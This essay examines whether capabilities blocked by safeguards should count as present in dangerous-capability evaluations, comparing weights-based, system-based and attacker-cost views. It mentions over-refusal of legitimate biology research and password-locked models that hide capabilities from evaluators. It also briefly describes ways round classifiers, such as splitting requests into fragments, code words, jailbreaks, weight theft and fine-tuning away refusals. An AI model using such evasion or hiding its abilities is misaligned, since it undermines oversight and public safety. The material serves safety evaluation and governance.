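# Should Gated but Intact Capabilities Count as Present in Dangerous Capability Evaluations?

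## What a gated capability is and why its status matters

A gated capability is an ability that an AI model has learned but that a safeguard blocks while the model runs. For example, a language model may know enough virology to help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, while a filter stops every conversation that comes near the subject. The filter keeps the knowledge from users but does not remove it from the model. Anyone testing the model for dangerous abilities has to decide whether to record this one as present.

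AI companies have taken on duties that depend on whether a dangerous capability counts as present. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing risks as their models grow more capable. That same year, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026).

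A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed from one conversation to the next. The model uses its weights to turn a prompt into activations, lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer until the last layer predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Activations last only while the model is processing a particular text.

Closed weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users access the model through an app or an API. Anyone can download open weights, change them and run them, and the developer cannot take back the downloaded copies.

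A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, describes methods ranging from question sets on biology or computer security to trials in which novices attempt a task with and without the model. Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that "would call for heightened mitigations", as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* puts it. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training build a biological or chemical weapon.

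### Gates that read the text

The simpler kind of gate is a classifier, a separate program that reads what goes into the model and what comes out. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the version that Anthropic built against weapons-related misuse. It works in four steps:

1. A user sends a prompt. An input classifier, itself a language model that Anthropic trained for this one job, reads the prompt and blocks it if it appears to seek forbidden content.
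2. If the prompt passes, the guarded model begins to answer.
3. An output classifier follows the answer token by token. At each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out harmful.
4. Once the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Anthropic trained both classifiers on synthetic examples it generated from a written list of what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals.

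Attackers later found they could split a request into harmless-looking fragments, or have the model answer in code words that made sense only alongside the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with a single classifier that evaluates each answer together with its prompt. To save computing power, it also added a much less compute-intensive detector that screens every exchange first and passes about 5.5% of them to the classifier. This detector uses the guarded model's activations instead of the text.

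### Gates that act on activations

A detector of this sort is called a probe. In the second kind of gate, a probe triggers steering, a change to the activations while the model is running. Two lines describe the whole mechanism:

p(h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

if p(h) > τ, then h′ = h − αv

The symbols mean the following:

- h is the activation at one layer for one token. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, it is a list of 4,096 numbers.
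- w is a list of the same length, which the developer learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless. Despite the letter, w belongs to the probe and is no part of the model's weights. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.
- b is a single number that shifts the total up or down.
- sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1, so that p(h) works as an estimated probability that the text is hazardous.
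- τ is the threshold, which the developer chooses.
- v is the steering vector, a direction in the space of activations that goes with the unwanted behaviour, and α is a positive number that sets how hard to push against it.
- h′ is the altered activation, which the next layer receives in place of h.

Suppose τ is 0.8. If w·h + b equals 2 for a prompt, the score is 0.88, so the gate subtracts αv from the activations. If the total is −2, the score is 0.12, and the gate leaves the activations unchanged.

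Developers usually find v by running the model on pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest and taking the difference between the activations. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes this as the most common approach. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant reply to make 10,000 contrasting pairs, then extracted the main direction along which the two groups differed. Their formula adds the vector because it points towards refusal, which is equivalent to subtracting one that points towards compliance. They measure how closely h matches a "condition vector" by the angle between them, whereas the formula above uses a sigmoid. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes this conditional step as "a gating mechanism".

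The condition matters because steering without one can also affect harmless requests. When *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) used probe vectors to steer three AI agents, the agents refused more harmful tasks but also more benign ones, which made the method impractical. A well-aimed gate does not affect harmless prompts. In an example from *AlphaSteer* (2025), the activation for a disguised harmful prompt lay on the border between the harmless and malicious clusters, and the unsteered model complied. Steering pushed the activation away from the harmless cluster and the model refused, while the activation for an ordinary prompt stayed where it was.

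Probes are already used commercially, though mostly for detection. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. There, a score above τ triggers a countermeasure instead of the normal answer. At Anthropic, it triggers the second classifier. The steering step comes from research on open models, which in Lee and colleagues' work had between 1.8 and 32 billion parameters.

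In all these designs the model's weights remain exactly as they were. The values of w, b, τ, α and v sit beside the model as a small extra file, and with α at zero the second line simply returns h. Whatever the weights could compute from h before, they can compute still. The probe even depends on this to some extent, since it can only recognise a hazardous topic that the weights have turned into a recognisable pattern. (Recognising a topic takes much less than giving competent help with it, so a probe that fires is weak evidence of dangerous ability.)

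### From a gate to absence

A gate is one of several ways to keep a model from giving dangerous help. The others change the weights, or change what the model learns in the first place. All these methods differ most in how much work someone with a copy of the weights must do to recover the ability.

| State | What the developer did | What someone with the weights would have to undo |
|---|---|---|
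| Gate | Put a detector, filter or steering step around the running model | Nothing in the weights. The gate is separate software, and they can run the model without it. |
| Refusal training | Trained the model to decline harmful requests | A learned habit of declining. The knowledge lies underneath. |
| Unlearning | Trained the model to do badly on the hazardous subject itself | The suppression, whose depth varies with the method and is hard to measure from outside. |
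| Absence | Left the relevant data out of training | Nothing. They would have to teach the ability, which takes data, skill and computing power. |

Refusal training and unlearning both suppress abilities by changing the model's weights. Refusal training teaches the model to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable, much as a separate classifier would, but leaves the ability to answer in place. Unlearning is meant to remove the ability itself, but Bengio and colleagues describe current algorithms as sometimes "non-robust", and modest further training has often restored suppressed abilities.

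The boundaries between the rows are not sharp. A developer could take a steering vector that applies to every prompt and write it into the model as a constant, and the same arithmetic would then count as suppression in the weights. Absence is also a matter of degree, because training-data filters miss some hazardous text. Most commercial systems combine several rows, with refusal training in the weights and classifiers around them. Switching off the classifiers leaves the refusal training in place, so to see everything the model can do, developers use a helpful-only model, a version without that training.

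### Capability, propensity and risk

Disputes over whether a gated ability is "present" often mix up capability, propensity, and risk. Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance. Risk concerns the harm that is likely to follow, and Bengio and colleagues define it as the combination of a harm's probability and severity.

Capability, propensity and risk do not always go together. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno points out that an obedient model is dangerous in the hands of a malicious user, even though its propensities are what its developer wanted. High capability can also go with modest risk. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering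 a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the practical work. Materials, equipment and manual skill were still obstacles.

A gate reduces the risk of harm by keeping users away from an ability, but an evaluator learns little from it about either the ability or the model's own inclinations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether a system "can be misused" for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how developers test them. He is describing the system with its safeguards in place. Someone else could say that the same model can help build a weapon, meaning the weights without those safeguards, and not contradict him.

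Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". This definition doesn't settle whether an active gate is one of those conditions, and evaluators disagree about it. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model from a system, which is one or more models together with other components such as filters and a user interface. A classifier is clearly part of the system rather than the model. A steering gate is harder to place because it works between the model's layers, but it is also an addition that someone can remove without changing the model's weights.

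### An invented example: 72, 9 and 60

Suppose a developer gives its new model a hazardous biology test scored out of 100. The developer's framework sets the capability threshold at 60. The model scores 72 with the gates off and 9 with the gates on, using the same weights in both runs. The numbers are invented.

The 9 is not a small amount of biology. If graders mark a blocked answer as wrong, and the gate either blocks an answer or leaves it alone, then

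score with gates on = score with gates off × (1 − r)

where r is the share of otherwise correct answers, by points, that the gate stops. Here r is 0.875, since 72 × 0.125 = 9. A stronger model that scores 90 behind a gate with r = 0.9 would also end up at 9. So would a model that never learned the subject, scores 9 without help from any gate, and has an r of zero. From the 9 alone, nobody could tell these three models apart.

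Several decisions, including the model's classification, depend on which score the developer compares with the threshold of 60. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds for the ordinary standard to suffice, or if they had passed a threshold and the company had put stronger safeguards in place and completed a follow-up assessment. Under a similar rule, the invented model would fall under the ordinary standard with a score of 9 and the stronger requirements with a score of 72.

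Whether a gated capability counts as present also affects how the developer secures the weights. A thief who copies them has no reason to run the gate, and so gets the model that scores 72. If the developer bases its security budget on the gated score of 9, it will spend too little on protecting the weights. Publishing the weights creates the same problem on a larger scale and permanently, because everyone who downloads them can leave out the gate and the developer cannot withdraw the copies.

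Publishing only one score could also mislead the public. Someone who sees only the 72 might think the company's app gives hazardous biology information to anyone who asks, when the app's users get the system that scored 9. If only the 9 is published, readers would probably conclude that the model does not know the subject.

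## Two direct answers: test the model without its gates, or test the system people use

The invented model scores 72 on hazardous biology with its gates off and 9 with them on, and its developer has to compare one of those scores with a threshold of 60. Supporters of the weights view would use the 72, because they hold that a capability belongs to the weights and that a gate is the developer's response to it. Supporters of the system view would use the 9, because nearly everyone outside the company uses the model through an app or an API that includes the gates.

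### The case for testing without the gates

The score of 9 depends on where the developer sets the gate. If the developer raises the detector's threshold τ to 0.99, the gate rarely fires and the score climbs towards 72. If τ is close to zero, the gate fires on nearly everything and the score drops to almost nothing. The model's knowledge of biology is the same at every threshold, so on the weights view the 9 mostly measures the gate.

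Gates also fail. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. Investigators got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists the main routes around a safeguard. Users can write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse. Customers can misuse services that let them train a closed model further, and outsiders or staff can steal the weights. The paper treats a test without gates as an estimate of the harm someone could do with unrestricted access.

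Developers sometimes turn the gate off for users they trust. In its December 2025 framework, xAI, which develops the Grok models, reserved the right to answer otherwise restricted requests from "vetted, highly trusted users" such as safety auditors and large business customers (xAI, 2025). The June 2026 version likewise allows the company to keep a model's full functionality for trusted parties, partners and government agencies (xAI, 2026). Gates can also differ between products. According to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the extra filters for subjects such as biological weapons run on "some deployment surfaces". The same weights can therefore be used in several systems, and a gates-on score applies only to the system the evaluator tested.

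### Counting the gate twice

Under many frameworks for dangerous capabilities, the developer first classifies the model by comparing its abilities with a threshold. If the model is over the threshold, the developer then has to show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI followed this order with three models it released in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and separately credits OpenAI's safeguards with reducing the risks enough.

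A gated score in the first step spoils the second. The gate in the example stops 87.5% of what the model would otherwise get right, which takes the score from 72 to 9. Suppose a reviewer now asks how much of the remaining danger the gate will stop, and applies the same 87.5% again:

72 × (1 − 0.875) × (1 − 0.875) ≈ 1.1

The right figure for an ordinary user is still 9. The reviewer subtracted the same protection twice, so their estimate is too low by a factor of eight.

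Few reviewers would write that sum down. They are more likely to let the score of 9 decide whether the gate is required. That score puts the model under the ordinary standard, which does not require a special gate for biology. The developer could then remove the gate and still be following its own rules, until someone retested the model and found that it scored 72. An inspector would make the same mistake by recording that a warehouse holds no explosives because the door was locked, under rules that require locks only for warehouses with explosives in them.

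A defender of the system view can answer the double-counting objection. The developer could credit the gate once, when it classifies the model, and commit to keeping the gate running and retesting after every change. It would then have no second step in which to credit the gate again. Double counting is therefore a problem with one procedure and doesn't rule out gates-on testing.

Such a commitment cannot bind someone who steals the model's weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists the security of model weights and the measures against misuse by users as separate components of companies' policies. A gate contributes only to the measures against misuse, so a score that takes the gate into account is a poor guide to how well the company should guard the weights.

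### The case for testing the system people use

People come to harm through systems that somebody can operate. Someone who asks the invented company's app for hazardous biology gets help that scores 9 points, regardless of what the weights could produce under other conditions. Similarly, testers crash cars with the seat belts and airbags fitted because that is how people drive them.

Defenders of the weights view also have trouble saying what belongs to the weights. Weights do nothing without a prompt, and evaluators usually add tools such as web search or a programming environment. Each addition changes the score, so the 72 is the result of one particular set-up. If a search tool counts when it raises the score, a defender of the system view can fairly ask why a filter should not count when it lowers the score.

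Overstating a danger can also do harm. A high hazard score leads a developer to add stronger filters, and filters that don't separate vaccine research from weapons research obstruct the vaccine research. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) rates the risk from refusing useful biology as "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". xAI has a commercial interest in that judgement, but the trade-off also appeared in tests by LatchBio, a biological-data company. LatchBio gave AI agents routine biology tasks and 46 tasks that looked routine but concealed a hazard. xAI's Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the concealed hazards and completed 64.8% of the routine work. No other model tested scored above 50% on both.

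Warnings can also lose their effect if a company classes one model after another as dangerous but users of its app never see anything dangerous. Those users may have stopped paying attention by the time a model arrives whose gates fail. This argument draws on experience with false alarms in other fields. It would be much weaker if companies always published the gates-on result next to the classification.

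### Harmful uplift as a measure

A percentage on a biology test, gated or not, is some distance from harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring harmful capability uplift instead: how much an AI model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, beyond what existing tools already allow. Their measure is a ratio,

U = HAI / H

where H is how well people do at a task without AI and HAI is how well they do with it. If U is 1, the model makes no difference. If U is 5, people do five times as well.

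An experiment needs at least three groups, according to Vaccaro and colleagues:

1. People work without AI but with search engines, documentation and other common resources. Denying them these would make the model look more dangerous than it is.
2. The AI system does the task by itself. This shows whether participants are contributing anything or just passing on a finished answer.
3. People work with the AI system, through the same interface they would have in real life.

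Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the test tasks have to be harmless substitutes. Researchers then need evidence that performance on the substitutes predicts performance on the real task.

In the third group, uplift supports the system view. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 10% of novices complete a stand-in task with the internet alone, 50% with the ungated model and 12% with the model behind its gate. Uplift (U) is 5 without the gate and 1.2 with it. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher. By that threshold, this model would be a cause for concern only without its gate.

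The ratio is the same for a rise from 10% to 50% as for a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, although the first produces far more capable people. When nobody succeeds without AI, H is zero and U becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly treat infinity as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, but this means one lucky novice can move the result from nothing to the maximum. They also want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size, and they do not accept "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. By that standard, the laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found no significant effect on practical work, would not be enough by itself to show that the effect was small.

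Researchers can measure uplift without adopting the system view, however. They can run the third group twice, with and without the gate, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest varying conditions such as the participants' training and whether the model is fine-tuned for the task. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines weapons capability as a model's ability to provide "significant capability uplift", so it treats uplift as a property of the model. The result also depends heavily on who participates. Volunteers who give up at the first refusal will make a gate look very effective, while a few who know how to write jailbreaks could bring U most of the way back to 5.

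### What xAI measures

xAI once had a written rule that followed the system view. (The company also trades as SpaceXAI, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) use a third name.) In August 2025, xAI (2025) adopted a "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment": the system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. xAI had built the set of queries with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It kept the rule in the December version of its framework.

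Earlier that year, xAI had considered limits on test scores, and its February draft (xAI, 2025) gave 15% as an example threshold for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about practical laboratory virology. The average expert virologist scores 22.1%. By August, Grok 4 was scoring 60% or more on the text-only questions with its safeguards removed. A 15% limit on ungated scores would have ruled the model out, but under the 1-in-20 rule the score made no difference.

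One weakness of the rule is therefore that it passes both a model that knows almost no virology and one that far outperforms virologists, as long as the safeguards stop 19 in 20 restricted queries. Letting 1 in 20 through is also lenient when someone can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a person who made 20 attempts would have a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that catches one version of a question will often catch the next, so the figure only illustrates how quickly the risk can grow with repeated attempts.

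Even under this rule, xAI published the ungated scores. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published on the same day as the August framework, reports how the model did without safeguards and how often the safeguarded system answered harmful requests. It adds that a high score on these tests means greater ability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk", which fits the system view well. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) keeps the same division and calls the ungated results "pre-mitigation performance". The main figures from the three cards are below.

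| Model and date of card | VCT, safeguards off | Hazardous-biology questions (WMDP-Bio), safeguards off | Harmful requests answered, safeguards on | The same under jailbreak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 60% (API), 71% (web) | 87% (API), 88% (web) | about 0% | 0–1% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 54% | 91% | about 0% | 0–2% |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 67.4% | 90.0% | 0.93% | 0.04–3.9%, depending on the attacks |

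xAI changed some of the tests between cards, so the columns are a poor guide to progress over time. The rows are more useful. In each of them, a model that answers around nine in ten hazardous-biology questions correctly sits inside a system that turns down nearly every openly harmful request.

xAI has since moved closer to the weights view. The framework of June 2026 no longer contains the 1-in-20 rule. Under it, the company judges the risk that remains once it has taken its safeguards into account, and uses that judgement to decide on release. But in the Grok 4.6 card xAI explains that it ran the capability tests without production safeguards, because these would "mask the model's full capability", and it compares the resulting scores with its safety thresholds. It also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version for the cybersecurity tests. So xAI now uses the ungated score for the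 threshold and the safeguarded system for the release decision. (Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported the arrival of a newer model in September.)

In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI states that the model falls below the thresholds for dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Yet the model scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the expert average. The June framework gives no figure for the thresholds, so xAI's claim is hard for outsiders to assess. Testing without the gates is of limited use to the public if the company does not publish the number it compares the score with.

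Outsiders have also found it hard to judge xAI's gates. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that four leading companies said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that they had responded with safeguards. The essay criticizes xAI for mentioning "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

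### Objections on both sides

Supporters of the system view object that no user can get the 72. Most users can't, but auditors, trusted customers, some employees and thieves can. Critics can object in turn that the 9 doesn't measure what these people can get. Supporters can reply that each of these people also uses a system, and that evaluators should test each system separately. This is a good answer, but it means that evaluators have to test the stolen copy too, which requires running the model without its gates, the test that the system view was meant to replace.

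Another objection to the weights view is that evaluators who include a search engine should also include the filter. Defenders can reply that an attacker with a copy of the weights would add whatever tools help and drop the filter, so a test that does the same matches how a real attacker would behave. This reply only works for people who have the weights, because someone typing into an app can't remove the filter.

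Neither number is as solid as it looks. Bowen and colleagues concede that a gates-off test can miss abilities that better prompts or tools would bring out. Their remedy is to treat the score as a lower bound and leave a safety margin. Gates-on results have a similar problem, because they vary with the requests that the tester happens to try. Grok 4.6 refused 100% of the dangerous requests in xAI's own biology suite and 59.2% of LatchBio's concealed hazards. Grok 4.20 answered almost no harmful chat requests but had a 30% violation rate on a test of malicious tasks for AI agents. More testing narrows the gap without closing it, since people keep inventing jailbreaks, and Bowen and colleagues therefore call the gates-on result a lower bound on the harm an adversary could cause. (LatchBio adds that Grok 4.6's refusals came mainly from the model's own intelligence and less from classifiers. A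 gates-on test can give credit to refusal training that a gate did nothing to earn.)

The two answers also give companies different incentives. If the classification depends on the weights alone, a company that builds a much better gate gets credit for it only at the next step, when it has to show that its safeguards are sufficient. That seems the right place. If the classification depends on the whole system, the company gets credit immediately, but it can also lower a worrying score by adding a crude filter the week before the test. Retesting after each change would catch a company that loosens its filter after the test, but it would not stop a company from choosing a crude filter in the first place.

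The two possible errors also differ in severity. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, which favours the more cautious number. xAI's point about blocked research favours the other number, but it is more about the quality of filters than about classification. A company can admit that its model scores 72 and still build a gate that lets vaccine researchers through.

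Both sides nevertheless accept the scores, and they agree that the gate stops most ordinary misuse but will sometimes fail. If the company publishes the weights, anybody can run the model without the gate, so the right score is 72 on either view. If the gate never failed and nobody could ever copy the weights or switch the gate off, the capability would still count as present on the weights view, but its presence wouldn't affect anyone's safety. The dispute has practical consequences only between these extremes, where the gate might fail and the weights might leak.

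Both answers also assume that a single score should determine the classification and everything that depends on it. This assumption is easier to doubt. A decision about an app and a decision about guarding a data centre concern different people with different access, so there is no obvious reason to base both on the same score.

### FAR.AI's case for publishing both figures

Bowen and colleagues drop that assumption. They argue that companies should report both a gates-off and a gates-on evaluation of every frontier model, because each corrects a mistake readers would make if they saw only the other. They call these evaluations "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation". They count refusal training as a mitigation, so their ideal gates-off model is a helpful-only model. Combining the two results gives four cases.

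| | The system refuses dangerous requests consistently | The system often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to offer through an API and as open weights | Possibly safe to deploy, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, stronger model |
| **Dangerous capability found** | Possibly safe through a restricted API; the developer should guard the weights and not release them | Not safe to deploy in any form until the developer improves the safeguards |

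To show how this would work, they tested four then-current models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they instead used about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons. The questions are mild enough that the models almost never refuse them, so the score gives a rough minimum for what the underlying model knows.

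For the gates-on figure, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests that a malicious user might make. They kept the 39 requests that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled unsafe. StrongREJECT, an automated grader, then judged whether each model had complied.

On the multiple-choice questions, o1 and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while the others complied with 10–15%. A reader who saw only the gates-off knowledge scores would have treated o1 and GPT-4o alike, although GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests several times as often.

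The verdicts depend heavily on the chosen cut-offs. If 60% accuracy is too high, GPT-4o belongs in the worst of the four cases, o1 might be acceptable through an API, and Claude and Gemini might be safe even as open weights. If anything up to 80% is tolerable, none of the four models counts as dangerous, and GPT-4o's compliance becomes a problem for the future. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the work, describes the cut-offs of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance as arbitrary and purely illustrative.

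The case study is too small to rank the models. Six compliant answers to 39 requests (15%) are consistent with a true rate between roughly 7% and 30%, so the data cannot firmly place even the better models below the 20% line. Answering multiple-choice chemistry questions is also very different from making a weapon. The study does show that a model's compliance does not always match its knowledge, and the argument relies only on that.

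An appendix on Meta's open Llama 3 models supports the point more directly. Bowen and colleagues used a small set of examples to train several of these models to stop refusing. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, refusals on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 85% to 6%, while accuracy on the multiple-choice chemistry questions stayed at 64%. Accuracy on the open-ended requests did not rise as refusals fell, though it would be expected to if the model had been withholding correct answers. Bowen and colleagues suspect the automated grading was unreliable and trust the multiple-choice results more.

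Bowen and colleagues also answer several objections to their proposal. One comes from people who see an evaluation as support for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They ask why a company should keep testing once it has shown that its model cannot cause the harm, or that its safeguards prevent it. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations also help with planning. A company can use a harmless model to find out whether its safeguards work before relying on them for a dangerous one. Another objection is that a helpful-only version would be worth stealing. They accept this and recommend strict limits on who can use it. Where publishing exact scores would itself be risky, they would have companies announce only whether the model crossed a threshold and give the details to government institutes in confidence.

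### Which figure triggers the threshold

Readers who see both figures are less likely to misunderstand either one. But the company's framework still contains a rule that begins "if the model scores above 60", and that rule has to be applied to a single score. A company that publishes both 72 and 9 can openly apply the rule to the 9 and avoid the stronger requirements.

The four cases from FAR.AI imply an answer. The gates-off result determines which row a model belongs in, and therefore whether the company may release the weights and how carefully it has to guard them. The gates-on result then determines whether the company may offer the model through an API. Under this scheme, the 72 triggers the threshold, and the 9 is part of the evidence that the company has dealt with the consequences. The gate is counted only once, at the second step.

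How reasonable this seems depends on what happens to a model above the threshold. If the company only has to show that its safeguards are good enough, people who hold the system view give up little by accepting the 72, because the company can still release its app and the vaccine researchers can still use it. If nobody may use a model above the threshold, accepting the 72 would mean banning a product that gives its users 9 points of help, and the objection that the score overstates the danger becomes strong. People may therefore disagree about which score to use because they disagree about what the threshold is for.

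Neither figure describes a determined attacker who has only the app. The 72 is the score with the gate removed and the 9 is the score when someone asks plainly, so this attacker will end up somewhere in between. Bowen and colleagues recognise this and ask for a third kind of test, which measures how well the safeguards withstand deliberate attack. The result of such a test depends on how long the testers spend. Suppose one team spends a week on the invented system and gets 40 points' worth of answers past the gate, while another spends three months and gets 65. Only the second result is above the threshold of 60, although both teams attacked the same weights and gate.

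## A third answer: presence depends on who could recover the capability and at what cost

A third view includes the difference between the two invented teams in its definition of presence. A capability is present for a particular actor if that actor could get it out of the model with the access and resources they have. The same capability can therefore be present for someone who has stolen the model and absent for someone using it through an app.

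### Defining K(a, r)

The view needs one function and one comparison:

K(a, r) = the best score that an actor with access a and resources r can obtain from the model

the capability is present for that actor if K(a, r) ≥ T

Access means what the actor can reach, such as the API or the weights themselves. Resources are whatever the actor can spend, including time, money, computing power and skill. T is the threshold, here 60. With invented figures, the running example looks like this:

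| Actor | Access | Resources | K(a, r) | Threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | API | One day | 9 | Below |
| Persistent user | API | One month | 31 | Below |
| Professional team | API | One week | 40 | Below |
| Professional team | API | Three months | 65 | Above |
| Holder of the weights | Weights | One hour | 72 | Above |
| Holder of the weights | Weights | Modest fine-tuning | 78 | Above |

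A gates-on test measures K for an ordinary user who makes little effort, which is the first row. A gates-off test approximates K for someone who holds the weights, but it misses the six points that this person could add by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on chosen examples). The same model is below the threshold for three of these actors and above it for the other three.

K never falls as r grows, since an actor with a bigger budget can leave part of it unspent. Wider access usually raises K too, although a frontier model's weights are of little use to a thief without the hardware to run them.

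"Best score" needs limits. With unlimited resources, anyone could hire virologists or train a new model from scratch, and K would be close to 100 for every model. The score therefore has to come from the model being tested. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) applies this limit to prompts. It defines a model as possessing a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself, as a French–English dictionary would in a test of translating single words.

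The actor also has to recognise a good answer. Someone who collects a thousand answers about growing a virus, only one of them correct, gains little if they can't tell which it is. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that hackers usually know at once whether an attack has worked, so repeated attempts are useful. A novice in a biology lab may have no such quick check, and would then gain less from the same budget.

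### Who holds versions of this view

Anthropic came close to this answer in version 2.2 of its scaling policy, which took effect in May 2025. To show that a model was below a threshold, the company had to demonstrate that its researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from it, even with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". The researchers had to assume that jailbreaks and theft were possible, test the model without its safety training, and consider what an attacker could add through fine-tuning or expert prompting. They also had to consider what techniques available to a "moderately resourced group" might achieve, meaning a group that does not build large amounts of custom infrastructure or use confidential information. In the notation above, Anthropic set a at the weights and r at a moderate budget.

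For a model over the threshold, the policy changed what testers had access to. They now posed as attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" and had to test the publicly available system. Anthropic also left a few of the best-equipped attackers out of its security standard, because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. In effect, it judged these attackers by uplift as well as by K.

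The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes the link to access more explicit. OpenAI tries to approximate everything its assumed adversary could extract from the model, and it adjusts the test to the access that adversary would have. If the company were going to release the weights, for example, the test should include fine-tuning. Similarly, developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, agree to match the relevant misusers' ability to draw out what the model can do.

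Greenblatt and colleagues use the language closest to the third view. If some prompt would bring out a capability but a party does not know that prompt, they call the capability hidden "from that party". The same capability could therefore be hidden from an auditor but not from the developer.

A developer can't call a capability absent under any of these sources just because ordinary users can't reach it. Anthropic and OpenAI both remove the model's refusals before measuring capability. They follow the weights view in choosing what to test, and consider who could recover the capability when deciding how hard to test.

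### Choosing the budget

A critic can ask why the evaluator should allow one month rather than two, since the choice can determine whether the capability counts as present. Suppose the professional team's score rises in a straight line from 40 after one week to 65 after thirteen. An evaluator who allows ten weeks will report about 59 and call the capability absent, while one who allows eleven will report about 61 and call it present. A company that wanted to avoid the stronger requirements could choose the shorter limit.

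The evaluator can avoid choosing by publishing the whole curve. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, recommend this for the computing power a model uses while working on a task. At the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), they ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and allowed between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens. On several benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and cybersecurity, scores kept rising well past the usual budgets. They argue that scores at large budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, while scores at small budgets indicate what everyone else could.

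From a curve, a reader can also work out the cost of reaching the threshold:

C(a) = the smallest r for which K(a, r) ≥ T

In the example, C is about eleven weeks of a professional team's time for the API and at most an hour for the weights. Somebody still has to judge which attackers could put in eleven weeks, but that is a factual question that people outside the company can debate.

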